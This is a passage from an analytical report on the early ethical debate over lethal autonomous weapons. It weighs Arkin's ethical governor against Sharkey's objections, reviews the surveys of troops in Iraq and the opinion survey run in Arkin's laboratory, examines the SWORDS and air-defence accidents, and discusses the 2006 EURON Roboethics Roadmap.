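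The proposal works well for weapons with nobody near them, but rifles are usually in someone's hands and tanks have crews. A robot that fires a missile at a rifle will kill the person holding it, even if the rifle is called the target. If the holder is an enemy fighter, the attack is normally lawful anyway, so Canning's distinction adds nothing. If he is a policeman, an ally or a householder guarding his family, the attack may be unlawful, so the robot still has to identify him. In Iraq, where many households owned a Kalashnikov, a rifle was weak evidence that its holder was an enemy fighter.

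Insurgents' weapons are also hard to recognise. A roadside bomb may look like rubbish, and its trigger may be a mobile phone. An enemy who learned the rule could leave old rifles on the roof of a school to draw fire. The robot would then need something like Arkin's governor to stop it from attacking the school.

Canning's rule would still protect soldiers who threw down their weapons and walked away, whether or not the robot recognized that they were surrendering. In Sparrow's example of the column that had laid down its arms, the rule would protect the prisoners if they stood far enough from the pile of weapons.

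### After the Army project

Communications of the ACM reported doubts about when, if ever, the Pentagon would use Arkin's design, and Arkin told the magazine that the project had been "a hard sell". He kept making the case for it, and presented the research to a defence industry association in *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2014). His curriculum vitae, *Ronald Craig Arkin*, also lists a 2017 paper on autonomous weapons in a United Nations series. He also hoped to adapt the work on guilt to robots that look after children and old people, adding emotions such as compassion.

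In 2024 DARPA began a programme, ASIMOV, to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. Arkin's project lacked tests of this kind, and his claim remains a hypothesis. The prohibition Miller proposed in 2025 would cover Arkin's robot unless an operator supervised it and could veto its attacks.

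## Early doubts that robots could tell soldiers from civilians

Arkin's governor can apply a rule about combatants only after another program has labelled a person as one, and Arkin left that program to other engineers. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, thought nobody could write such a program yet and perhaps nobody ever would. In *Automated Killers and the Computing Profession* (2007), he warned computer scientists that armies were turning their research into killing machines. In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), he objected to American plans to move in stages from a human in the loop to a human on the loop and then to full autonomy.

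Sharkey argued that sensors could not pick out combatants and that the laws of war contain no definition of a civilian that a programmer could use. He also argued that computers lack the common sense needed to read people's intentions, and that proportionality has no agreed measure. The claim about sensors described the machines of his day, so better machines could overturn it. The claims about the definition and proportionality concern the law, so they would apply to any machine. Sharkey suspected that no machine would acquire enough common sense either, but his evidence came from the computers he knew.

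### What the sensors could pick up

In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), Sharkey wrote that a robot could carry cameras, lasers, sonar, and infrared and temperature sensors, but that these might show little more than that something was a human being. Some laboratory programs could recognise a face or an expression, but not on people moving about in real time. British teenagers were already defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

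Sharkey compared future robots with the BLU-108, an American munition that finds its own targets. It descends by parachute until a rocket spins it back upwards, then releases four warheads called Skeets. Each Skeet searches for heat with an infrared sensor and checks the target's profile with a laser. It can tell a vehicle from the ground around it, but over a town it would destroy buses and cars as readily as army trucks. Sharkey thought the weapon was lawful only because a person decided where to drop it. Its warheads could reach no further than 820 feet, whereas a mobile robot could travel as far as its fuel or battery allowed. Drawing on his 2008 paper, *Grounds for Discrimination*, he predicted that for the next 25 years robots would at best match the BLU-108, able to sense a target but unable to tell whether it was a civilian.

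The Israeli Harpy drone circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives on the radar if it is not friendly. As Sharkey points out in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), it cannot tell whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school.

Sharkey doubted that robots could follow Canning's rule of attacking only weapons. In *Killing Made Easy* (2012), he imagines a robot that kills a little girl because she points her ice cream at it to offer it some.

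Sparrow conceded that robots might raise much the same problems as ordinary bombing if every enemy wore a clearly marked uniform or, better still, a radio tag. He also conceded that lawyers could treat a robot confined to a "kill box" like a bombing mission. He objected to robots that roam among civilians, and he thought armies wanted robots mainly to fight insurgents, who live among civilians. That was true of Iraq, but it leaves out ship defences such as the Phalanx. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he argues that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually admitted, although he still finds something wrong with it.

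### A definition that a programmer could use

Sharkey objects that a programmer who gives a robot the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" must also define "civilian", and that the laws of war offer no definition the programmer could use. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense. The 1977 protocol defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to certain categories of combatant, and adds that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

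The condition "not a combatant" is easy to write, but a robot would struggle to check it because being a combatant depends on facts that a camera cannot see, such as membership of an armed force. A soldier on leave in jeans is still a combatant. Civilians also lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and lawyers disagree about when that begins and ends for a farmer who plants a bomb at night and ploughs his field the next day. The distinction is even harder to apply to insurgent groups. Sharkey told Dabringer that asking who their civilians are is like asking who the civilians of the railway workers or the bakers are.

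These difficulties affect soldiers too, so they do not show that a machine must do worse. Sharkey also assumes that a computer needs a written procedure, which he compares to a knitting pattern, but a program can learn from labelled examples instead. Programs recognise cats in photographs very well, for example, though nobody has written a precise definition of a cat.

But somebody has to label the examples, and each label records that person's answer to a legal question. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, that an Israeli army program called Lavender had learned from data on known militants and marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspects. One source said the training data included civil defence workers because the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The army denied using artificial intelligence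 to identify militants. If the source was right, learning from examples let the developers avoid writing a definition, but the program still used a bad one. The technical obstacle Sharkey described is therefore smaller than he thought, but the legal problem behind it remains.

### Reading what people intend

Sharkey thought that even a robot with excellent sensors and a clear definition of a civilian would lack what psychologists call a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people intend and predict what they will do. His examples were children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. Human Rights Watch took up the argument in 2012 with the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier.

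The mother is the best of these examples because the law clearly protects her and her children, and a soldier would probably understand the scene at once. The empty rifles are a weaker example because a soldier may not know they are empty either. Sharkey also described troops who let insurgents pass with a coffin and took off their helmets out of respect. Arkin's rule protecting cemeteries would not have covered a coffin on an open road. The insurgents may still have been lawful targets, so the soldiers probably did more than the law required. The story is therefore good evidence that a machine would not show mercy, but weaker evidence that it would break the law.

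Sharkey argued that there is a very large, possibly infinite, set of exceptions that nobody could list in advance. Soldiers do not learn a complete list either. They apply what they know to cases they have never seen, and a program would have to do the same to match them. In 2012 Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be "computationally intractable", meaning it would need more computing than anyone could supply. He gave no proof, and he conceded in a note that an unforeseen breakthrough could change his mind.

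Programs can now explain why children with toy guns in a clear photograph are probably harmless. This is evidence against the suspicion that no computer could make such a judgement. It is much weaker evidence that a drone could do so from two seconds of blurred video taken at dusk, or when facing an enemy who knows what the program looks for.

### Twenty combatants in a crowd

Even a good detector can be dangerous where combatants are rare. In an example invented for this report, a market square holds 1,000 people, of whom 20 are combatants without uniforms. A detector that finds 95 per cent of combatants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians would flag 19 combatants and 49 civilians.

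- Combatants flagged: 95 per cent of 20 = 19
- Civilians flagged: 5 per cent of 980 = 49
- Share of flagged people who are combatants: 19 ÷ (19 + 49) = 28 per cent

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of combatants and 95 per cent of civilians. In a square with 20 combatants and 980 civilians, it would flag 19 combatants and 49 civilians, so 72 per cent of the people it flagged would be civilians. This happens because civilians outnumber combatants by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among civilians produces more flags than a high success rate among combatants. On a battlefield with 800 combatants and 200 civilians, the same detector would flag 760 combatants and 10 civilians, and about 99 per cent of its flags would be correct. For nine in ten of its flags in the square to be correct, it could flag only two of the 980 civilians, an error rate of about 0.2 per cent.

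This matters for the certainty threshold in Arkin's design. If his robot based its estimates on battlefield data, it could report 99 per cent certainty that people in the square were soldiers when most of them were civilians. If it allowed for the mix of people there, its certainty would be 28 per cent, and the 1977 protocol would require it to treat all 68 as civilians until it had better evidence.

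The robot could get more information by moving and looking again, as Arkin intended. If the errors in the two looks were unrelated, it would still flag 18 of the combatants but only two or three of the civilians. In practice the errors would often be related, because a farmer with a shovel over his shoulder may look armed from both sides of the square.

A human sentry with this detector's error rate would also flag mostly civilians, so the example does not show whether a robot would do worse than a soldier.

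### How many civilian deaths are too many

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim point that will do the least harm to civilians, for which American forces already had software called "bugsplat". In his example of an attack near a school with 200 children, the right bomb might kill 50 of them instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Arkin's governor calculated an answer to the easy problem, but for the hard one it used a table of hypothetical figures from his group.

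According to Sharkey, the law provides no unit for weighing a dead insurgent against a dead child. Military advantage is also uncertain. If there is only an even chance that a commander is in a house, the expected advantage of bombing it is half what it would be if he were certainly there, but the expected harm to the family next door is the same. That probability is often a guess. In 2002, CIA operators thought a man in Afghanistan was Osama bin Laden and fired a Hellfire missile, killing three people who, according to later reports, were local men looking for scrap metal. People can also be targeted for personal reasons, as when officials in South Vietnam put names on an American assassination list to erase gambling debts or resolve family quarrels.

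In the interview for Dabringer's volume, Sharkey suggested a test for bias, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls, in which the person judging an attack should not know the nationality, religion or ideology of the people it may kill. He described a drone strike on a village in which senior officers had known that children would probably die but thought the target justified the attack. DNA tests later showed that the target had not been there. Sharkey asked whether the officers would have made the same calculation if they had just heard that a group of American schoolchildren might be visiting the village.

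All these mistakes and biases were human, so they support Arkin's case as much as Sharkey's. Sharkey admits that commanders make proportionality decisions almost daily using a subjective measure, so the lack of an objective measure is not enough to show that machines should not make them. He wants commanders to keep making these decisions because they have experience, understand the situation and can answer for what they do. That is mainly a moral argument about who should decide, and better technology would not answer it.

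Later evidence supports Sharkey's view that there is no agreed measure of acceptable civilian deaths. In an experiment published in 2020, the philosopher Daniel Statman and colleagues asked military officers and academic experts how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in hypothetical attacks, and the answers varied widely. Engineers therefore have no correct answer to test a program against. The results are also a problem for Sharkey, because they suggest that experienced commanders do not reliably reach the same judgement.

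### Arkin's bet and the comparison with soldiers

Arkin expected engineers to solve the problem of telling soldiers from civilians and have the technology in operation within 25 years. Sharkey thought this far too optimistic, and by 2010 they had bet a pint of beer on it, with a deadline of about 2035. As Sharkey described it, the bet did not specify what error rate would count as a solution.

Arkin replied to such doubts mainly by comparing robots with soldiers, who also make mistakes. Because a robot need not protect itself, its commander could set a stricter threshold for firing in a market square, which would spare more civilians but let more combatants escape. A commander with no troops at risk might accept that, but one whose troops were under fire might lower the threshold.

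Others shared Arkin's optimism. Guy Edwards, a wing commander in the Royal Air Force, wrote in *Air Power Review* that no argument against highly automated weapons was truly compelling and that their risks would be acceptable. Anderson and Waxman argued that insisting on individual criminal liability could block the use of machines that would reduce harm to civilians. They cited Arkin's work as an ambitious effort to turn distinction and proportionality into algorithms.

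Sharkey answered that they had misunderstood Arkin's governor, which could not by itself tell "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank" apart. He was right about distinction, but he went too far in saying Arkin was doing no research on proportionality, since the governor did handle the easy proportionality problem. On liability, he replied that more civilians could die if nobody had to answer for their deaths.

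Sharkey also thought Arkin's vocabulary made robots compare more favorably with soldiers than they should. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had warned against "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND that describe what a programmer hopes a program will do. Sharkey considered Arkin's "guilt" one of these and compared it to a thermostat that turns off the heating. In *Danger, danger* (Times Higher Education, 2009), he complained that the military had "a strange view of AI based on science fiction".

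Renaming the variable would not change how many people the robot killed, but the criticism does make Arkin's claim clearer. Researchers can ask whether an army that uses the robot kills fewer people unlawfully, rather than whether the robot is more ethical than a soldier. Sharkey accepted that software like Arkin's could be a valuable safety constraint that reduces civilian deaths. He doubted that misconduct by soldiers was a reason to fund it, and wanted the money spent on ethical training, monitoring and accountability.

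### What machines have learned since

The claim about sensors has weakened most. Image recognition improved rapidly after 2012, when neural networks trained on large collections of photographs began to beat older methods by a wide margin. Ordinary software can now tell a bus from a truck and follow a face through moving video, so Sharkey's prediction that robots would do no better than the BLU-108 until the mid-2030s was wrong about vehicles. He also worried that a weapon chasing a truck might switch to a school bus that the truck was overtaking, a mistake current software could often avoid. In a harder version, the robot must tell a bus full of schoolchildren from a bus full of guards. Better software helps little with that if the camera cannot see inside the bus.

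Something close to his ice cream example happened in October 2025, when police handcuffed a teenager outside his high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. An AI system monitoring the school's cameras had mistaken his bag of crisps for a gun. Security staff had checked the image and cancelled the alert, but the police came anyway. Nearly every pupil such a system monitors is unarmed, so even a very low error rate will produce false alarms.

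Military figures are scarcer. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for the Pentagon's Maven software and less than 30 per cent for the software in snow. Newer versions may well have caught up. But these figures cover tanks, which are much easier to recognise than insurgents. They also leave out how often the soldiers or the software reported a tank where there was none, and false alarms of this kind did most of the harm in the market square.

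To test Arkin's hypothesis, researchers would have to show the same street scenes to soldiers and to software, under the same time pressure, and count the combatants each missed and the civilians each mistook for combatants. They would also need to know who the people in the scenes were. In a real insurgency, investigators often cannot establish this even after a shooting, as the disputes over casualty figures from drone strikes in Pakistan show.

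## Surveys and accidents: the data the authors had

Arkin and Sharkey had little data on the questions they were asking, which were how soldiers behave and how machines fail, respectively. The early texts rely on one Army survey of troops in Iraq for soldiers' conduct, and on news reports for a handful of accidents. Arkin's laboratory also ran its own opinion survey on lethal robots.

### What troops in Iraq admitted

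In 2006 the commander of the multinational force in Iraq asked the US Army Surgeon General's Office to send a team to assess his troops' mental health. The Army had sent such teams since 2003, but this was the first to ask about ethics. It surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. Its report, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), deals mainly with stress, suicide and care.

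About 10 per cent of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants or unnecessarily damaged property. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* reports that only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life, and fewer than half would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. Nearly a third had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do, despite ethics training.

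The survey does not support Lin and colleagues' view that, with so much unlawful behaviour, doing better than humans appeared to be "a low standard to satisfy". Its 10 per cent figure covers theft, needless damage to property, and hitting or kicking people, but not killing them. It measures the number of offenders rather than offences, so a marine who kicked one man counts the same as one who did it every week. The troops were reporting on themselves, and some probably did not admit what they had done.

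A robot would easily do better than soldiers on this list, because it has no reason to steal or to kick anyone. But Sharkey feared that a robot would mistake a farmer for a fighter and shoot. The results that Lin and colleagues quote don't show how often soldiers made that mistake, so they can't be used to compare soldiers with robots on this point.

The results give some support to Arkin's view that emotion causes misconduct. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, misconduct was more frequent among troops under more stress, and soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to hit or kick a non-combatant. An army can act on these findings without using robots. Congress asked for a plan, and the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008) covers mental health resources, the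 length of deployments and better ethics training.

Better mental health care alone would probably not have prevented most of the abuse. Suppose that one soldier in five had a mental health problem, roughly what the survey found, and that having one doubled a soldier's chance of hitting or kicking someone. If 3 per cent of the healthy soldiers did so, 6 per cent of the others would, making the overall rate 3.6 per cent, and most of the offenders would be healthy. Curing everyone would lower the overall rate to 3 per cent, a fall of one-sixth.

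The U.S. Army surveyed another 2,295 soldiers in Iraq in October and November 2007 for *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008). Lin and colleagues describe the results as similar to those from 2006. That makes it less likely that the 2006 team had happened to survey unusually bad units, but a second round of self-reports has the same gaps as the first.

### Arkin's opinion survey

Lilia Moshkina, who worked in Arkin's laboratory, ran the opinion survey with him as part of his Army project, and they reported it in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007). They believed it was the first formal survey of its kind. They asked people to compare a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including whether to kill. Respondents said how far they agreed with using each in six roles, such as reconnaissance and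 crowd control, and whether it was acceptable for each to take human life in open war or covert operations, at home or abroad.

Almost everyone who took part had to request a link. Moshkina and Arkin advertised in robotics newsletters, at conferences and in online discussion groups, and articles in *The Economist* and *Der Spiegel* mentioned the survey. Of the 618 people who requested and received a link, 504 responded. Moshkina and Arkin also e-mailed 268 state politicians in Georgia and Oregon, and 13 responded. After discarding incomplete responses, the researchers had 430 to analyse.

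The 82 per cent response rate covers only people who had already asked to take part. The rate was 5 per cent among the politicians, whom the researchers approached uninvited.

Respondents were grouped by the experience they reported. Of these, 234 had worked in robotics research, 127 had military experience and 69 had made policy. The 116 who had done none of these counted as the general public. Moshkina and Arkin report that 27 per cent of the roboticists also had military experience and 16 per cent also had policymaking experience, or about 63 and 37 people. So about half of the "military" respondents and more than half of the "policymakers" were also roboticists, and the survey is a poor guide to what officers or legislators think.

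This table gives the percentage in each group who agreed that it was acceptable for each kind of fighter to take human life, averaged over the four situations:

| Group | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 68 | 56 | 33 |
| Roboticists | 65 | 54 | 31 |
| Military | 79 | 70 | 44 |
| Policymakers | 81 | 71 | 45 |
| General public | 64 | 49 | 25 |

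The question specified that the killing would be consistent with the laws of war, a point on which Arkin and Sharkey disagreed. Even so, 56 per cent of respondents rejected killing by an autonomous robot. Some may not have believed that a robot could obey the law. The others must have had a different objection, which Arkin's governor could not resolve however well it worked.

Respondents accepted autonomous robots more readily when they expected less violence. About 85 per cent accepted them for reconnaissance, against 40 per cent for direct combat and 30 per cent for crowd control. Two-thirds wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers do. Sixty-nine per cent shared Asaro's worry that robots would make wars easier to start, though this figure measures only how common the worry was.

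Most respondents also thought that a robot should be able to refuse an order it found unethical. Arkin's two papers give different shares for roboticists. The figures in the full report add up to 56 per cent, while Moshkina and Arkin's 2008 paper *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, which covers only the roboticists, gives 66 per cent.

If an autonomous robot killed someone in error, 77 per cent of respondents would hold senior military authorities significantly responsible, 71 per cent the designer and 41 per cent the robot. Sparrow had argued that it would be unjust to blame any of them. The answers do not refute him, because he accepted that people might insist on blaming somebody, but they suggest that an army would have little trouble getting the public to accept a culprit.

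Moshkina and Arkin acknowledged that their respondents were "a self-selected group by interest". They ran statistical tests only on the roboticists, whom their advertisements had reached most widely. Even that sample wasn't random, since the roboticists who cared most were still the most likely to answer. Among those who answered, people raised in the United States were more willing to accept lethal force, averaging 2.4 on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), against 3.3 for people raised elsewhere.

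The overall direction of the survey's bias is unclear. Respondents were 89 per cent male, and 86 per cent had a positive attitude to robots. Of the 87 people who left the survey incomplete, 43 per cent stopped when the questions about using soldiers and robots in war began, which Moshkina and Arkin put down to discomfort with the subject. These figures suggest that the survey overstates support for lethal robots, but a magazine article about killer robots may also have drawn in people who were angry about them.

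### The South African gun

In October 2007 a computer-controlled anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14 during a training exercise. Lin and colleagues called the gun a "semi-autonomous robotic cannon" and cited the accident to show that military robots could fail. Their passage was about failures "on the battlefield", although this one happened in training.

They did not give a cause. Some early press reports suggested a computer fault, but a military inquiry reportedly blamed a mechanical one. If a part broke, the cause was not a program mistaking a soldier for an aircraft, and better target recognition would not have saved anyone. Arkin's governor would not have helped either, because it withholds permission to fire and cannot stop a broken mount from moving. The accident is a good argument for keeping people away from the muzzle of a powered gun and inspecting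 the gun often, whether or not it has a computer.

### How the SWORDS story grew

In the summer of 2007 the Army sent three remotely operated SWORDS robots armed with machine guns to Iraq. The following April a reporter from *Popular Mechanics* asked Kevin Fahey, the Army's programme executive officer for ground forces, what had happened to them. Fahey said that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move" and that nobody had been hurt. The magazine concluded that a robot had swung round in the wrong direction and that the Army had withdrawn all three.

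Other writers added to this account within days. Patel (2008) reported in *Army brings armed robots home from Iraq over control issues* that the robots were on their way home. Gizmodo speculated in *Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters in Iraq, Army Pulls Plug* that the gun had pointed at friendly troops. By 11 April, The Register was reporting in *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) that the robots had "apparently attempted" to aim at their comrades. Much of that article is a joke about droid assassins, and the only person it quotes about the incident is Fahey, who had not said that the gun pointed at anyone.

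Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) quickly corrected the story. In it, Fahey wrote that the robots were still deployed, and Cynthia Black, a spokeswoman for their maker, Foster-Miller, called the story "an urban legend". She said that SWORDS had moved without a command three times, all before its 2006 safety certification. A loose wire caused one movement and a broken solder joint another. In the third case, testers left a robot running on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours until its motor overheated and shut off, and it slid back down.

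Magnuson, in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, reported from the same conference that the Army had put the robots behind sandbags in fixed positions because its leaders thought them unsafe for combat missions. Robert Quinn of Foster-Miller complained that the Army might as well have put the gun on a tripod. Fahey told the conference that the turret had moved without a command. The gun never fired on its own, he said, but "everybody lost confidence in it".

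These statements can all be true if the gun moved only during testing and the generals stayed nervous afterwards. But Fahey did not say when or where it moved. *Popular Mechanics* looked into the matter again and, according to Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor*, attributed much of the sensation to bloggers. It still could not find out what the remaining "technical issues" were. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a paper by an Army officer at the Naval War College, quotes the Army's statement that SWORDS had no current funding and had done surveillance and guard duty without using its gun in combat.

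In December 2008 Lin and colleagues reported both the claim that the guns had turned on friendly soldiers and the denial, and said that the full story did not seem to have emerged. That was fair, but it treated the two versions more equally than they deserved. Their source for the claim was Lewis Page, who wrote the joking article in The Register, and nobody with direct knowledge of the robots is on record as saying that it happened.

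Even in its most alarming form, the story was about a loose or faulty machine that a soldier was supposed to control. SWORDS had no software for choosing targets, so its faults were not evidence of how well such software would work. Fahey's other remarks were more useful. He said that the Army had rushed the robot's development, without thorough engineering, to meet an urgent request, and that a serious accident could stop it from fielding armed robots for 10 to 20 years. A programme manager who believes this has a strong reason to test carefully, but also a reason to say as little as possible when something goes wrong.

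### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Accidents with air defences bear more directly on autonomous weapons, because air defence computers help to decide what counts as a target. Arkin cited the case in which the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner as an example of human error. The ship's computer recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

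Singer drew nearly the opposite lesson. In his account, the computer had marked the airliner as a possible fighter, and nobody in the control room was willing to challenge it. Both descriptions can be right. An autonomous ship that relied on its height data might have held its fire, but one that relied on the fighter label would have killed the same 290 people. We therefore cannot tell from this case whether removing the crew from the decision to fire would have saved the airliner.

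The crews of the Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 had only seconds to overrule the computer. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the campaign. With so many friendly flights, even a tiny chance of misidentifying each one made an accident likely. Finding 20 combatants in a crowded market square is difficult for the same reason.

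Crewed aircraft also hit their own side. In 2002 an American pilot bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan, killing four, and the Air Force found him guilty of dereliction of duty. Schneier, in *History and Ethics of Military Robots*, quotes an article by Singer in which a Navy officer asks who would have answered for the bombing if an autonomous aircraft had carried it out. The officer suggested the programmers, the squadron's commander and the commander who had authorised the aircraft's use. The comparison is useful for Sparrow's question about blame, but it is not evidence of which kind of aircraft would bomb the wrong people more often.

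### The trial that nobody ran

The South African deaths disproved any claim that computer-controlled guns were harmless to their own side, and the Army's survey undercut the assumption that training in the laws of war was enough to make troops obey them. Testing Arkin's hypothesis requires comparing how often soldiers and robots break the law, which takes far more than single cases.

Suppose that soldiers wrongly shoot someone in one of every 1,000 encounters with civilians, a figure invented for illustration. A robot with the same error rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a mistake, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Its makers would therefore need about 3,000 faultless encounters before they could be reasonably confident that it did better than soldiers. If they then changed the software in any important way, they would have to start counting again.

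An army could not ethically collect this evidence on a real street, because the robot's mistakes would kill civilians, but it could stage the encounters at a training centre with actors and laser training weapons. None of the founding texts reports such a trial comparing robots with soldiers. According to Shay, the Army halted its test of SWORDS in Iraq before the robots had fired a shot.

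## The European Roboethics Roadmap of 2006

No trials had compared robots with soldiers, so the early debate relied heavily on what informed people expected to go wrong. In 2006 the European Robotics Research Network (EURON) gathered such expectations from more than 50 scientists and technologists. Gianmarco Veruggio's Scuola di Robotica (School of Robotics) in Genoa edited them into a catalogue of ethical problems, the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006). Its 42 pages cover all of robotics, from surgical instruments to toy dogs, with about one page on military robots.

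### From Sanremo to Genoa

Veruggio, an engineer, coined the word "roboethics" in 2002. He liked it because it recalled "bioethics" and because he believed that naming a thing gives it reality. In support he quoted the Latin phrase *nomina sunt consequentia rerum*, though it means nearly the reverse, that names follow from things. He launched the word in January 2004 at a symposium in Alfred Nobel's former villa in Sanremo.

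The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui found three attitudes among the roboticists there. Some thought their work was purely technical and carried no moral responsibility. Others asked whether robots would respect social conventions, for instance when helping old people. A third group worried about long-term effects such as the gap between rich and poor countries. Her examples did not include weapons.

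War came up the following year in *The Birth of Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2005), where Veruggio wrote that robots would change how people fight wars, and that war would be "far less costly" if nobody had to worry about human life. He put this under the heading of deliberate abuse and terrorism, so he presumably meant it as a warning. If so, he stated Asaro's worry about easier wars three years before Asaro's paper. He wrote the text for a Barcelona workshop organised by a new roboethics committee at the IEEE, the international engineers' association. Ronald Arkin was one of the committee's three members.

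EURON agreed in 2005 to fund a longer workshop, which Veruggio first planned for Rome that October. It met instead in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, Veruggio's conference paper on the project, explains that the organisers chose participants for their earlier work on the ethics of technology, their interest in applied ethics and their "cross-cultural attitude". They did not require knowledge of war. The Roadmap names 13 disciplines that roboethics needs, including law, theology and industrial design, but not military or security studies.

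Scuola di Robotica issued Release 1.1 in July 2006. It carried the label "restricted circulation", although Veruggio published much of the text elsewhere that year.

### What the contributors chose to cover

The contributors looked only ten years ahead and thought it premature to discuss whether robots might become conscious or deserve rights. This ten-year limit excludes Sparrow's bomber, which acts for its own reasons, but includes armed drones and air-defence guns.

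The European Roboethics Roadmap examines the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, and leaves aside the "artificial ethics" of the machines. Veruggio thought that only a person with free will can have ethics. The contributors believed that nobody could build ethics into a robot's control system until roboethics was established in society. Arkin, who proposed his project to the US Army in the same year, began instead with rules for the machine. The roadmap's approach focuses on people who can be held responsible for their actions, but the designer of an armed robot still has to decide what it may shoot at.

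Their third decision was to list problems without laying down principles, because they did not see themselves as a committee with the authority to issue a declaration and thought the questions had no easy answers. Veruggio called the result an "Open Work" that parliaments, laboratories, companies and the press should help improve.

The contributors wanted roboticists to think about ethics before a disaster forced them to, as had happened to nuclear physicists. They also wrote that robotics had not yet faced practical ethical cases or dramatic situations, which was wrong by their own definition of the field. The Roadmap lists unmanned aircraft and defence systems that control weapons as military robots. By July 2006, Predators had been firing missiles for almost five years, and Patriot batteries had shot down two allied aircraft.

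According to the Roadmap's introduction, the contributors felt that military robots, and their possible use against populations without such technology, deserved "a focused and tailor-made investigation". Veruggio and his colleague Fiorella Operto repeat the sentence in their journal article *Roboethics* (2006). It could mean that the Roadmap gives these problems priority over robot rights, or that somebody should study them separately. The second reading fits better, because the Roadmap gives military robots a single page.

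### The page on military robots

The contributors divide military robots into three classes:

- "Intelligent weapons" are existing kinds of weapon with robotics added, including tanks, missiles, torpedoes, spy planes and remotely piloted bombers.
- "Robot soldiers" are humanoid machines that would replace soldiers in street fighting, patrols and guard duty.
- "Superhumans" are soldiers with powered exoskeletons, extra sensors or augmented-reality displays.

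This classification is based on what the machine looks like, not on who decides to fire. It puts a remotely piloted bomber in the same class as an autonomous submarine, although it is much easier to identify the person responsible for the bomber's attacks. A soldier in an exoskeleton still pulls the trigger, so the suit creates no new problem of blame. The augmented-reality display might, if it marked people as enemies. The soldier would then be like Sparrow's pilot, who shoots at an icon he cannot check.

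The European Roboethics Roadmap predicted that humanoids would replace soldiers one for one, without any change to the rules of engagement. This is doubtful because these rules normally let soldiers fire in self-defence. A robot has no life to defend, so an army would have to rewrite the rules or explain why a machine needs the same permission. Armies also had no humanoid infantry by 2016, when the Roadmap's ten-year horizon ended.

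Six pages earlier, the Roadmap had recommended safeguards for commercial humanoids. Operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy when they cannot guarantee that it will behave correctly. Robots should have identification numbers, protection against tampering and a recorder like an aircraft's black box. The Roadmap also called on roboticists to adopt the spirit of a declaration signed in Fukuoka, Japan, in 2004, which predicted that robots would help to create "a safe and peaceful society". None of these recommendations appears on the military page, although a humanoid that fights in towns needs a recorder and a limit on its autonomy far more than one that guides museum visitors.

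#### Benefits

The page lists four benefits. An army with robots would be stronger, enhanced soldiers would perform better than ordinary ones, and fewer people would die "in the Robotized Army". The fourth benefit is "unemotional behaviour, potentially more ethical than humans".

As the Roadmap words it, the lower death toll benefits only the army that owns the robots. Veruggio had treated cheaper war as a danger in 2005, but the Roadmap counts the lives saved simply as a benefit and does not mention that the saving might encourage governments to fight more often.

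Arkin later turned the claim about ethics into a design for a robot that obeys the laws of war. The chairs of the IEEE committee met in Genoa during the workshop, so he may have discussed the idea there, but the Roadmap does not attribute it to anyone. The claim also fits badly with the contributors' decision to leave the ethics of machines aside, because if only people can have ethics, a robot cannot be more ethical than a soldier. The Roadmap gives no evidence for the claim, and the US Army had not yet surveyed its troops in Iraq about their conduct.

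#### Problems

The page lists six problems. Three of them also appear, in similar or identical words, in the section on household robots such as cleaners and babysitters:

| Problem with military robots | Matching problem with household robots |
|---|---|
| They cannot manage the complexity of a hostile scene | None |
| Machine learning makes their behaviour unpredictable | The same |
| Someone must assign liability for misbehaviour or crimes | The same |
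| People in mixed teams may have psychological problems | People in robotised surroundings may have them |
| It may be hard to tell humans from robots | None |
| Enhanced soldiers may suffer stress and dehumanisation | None |

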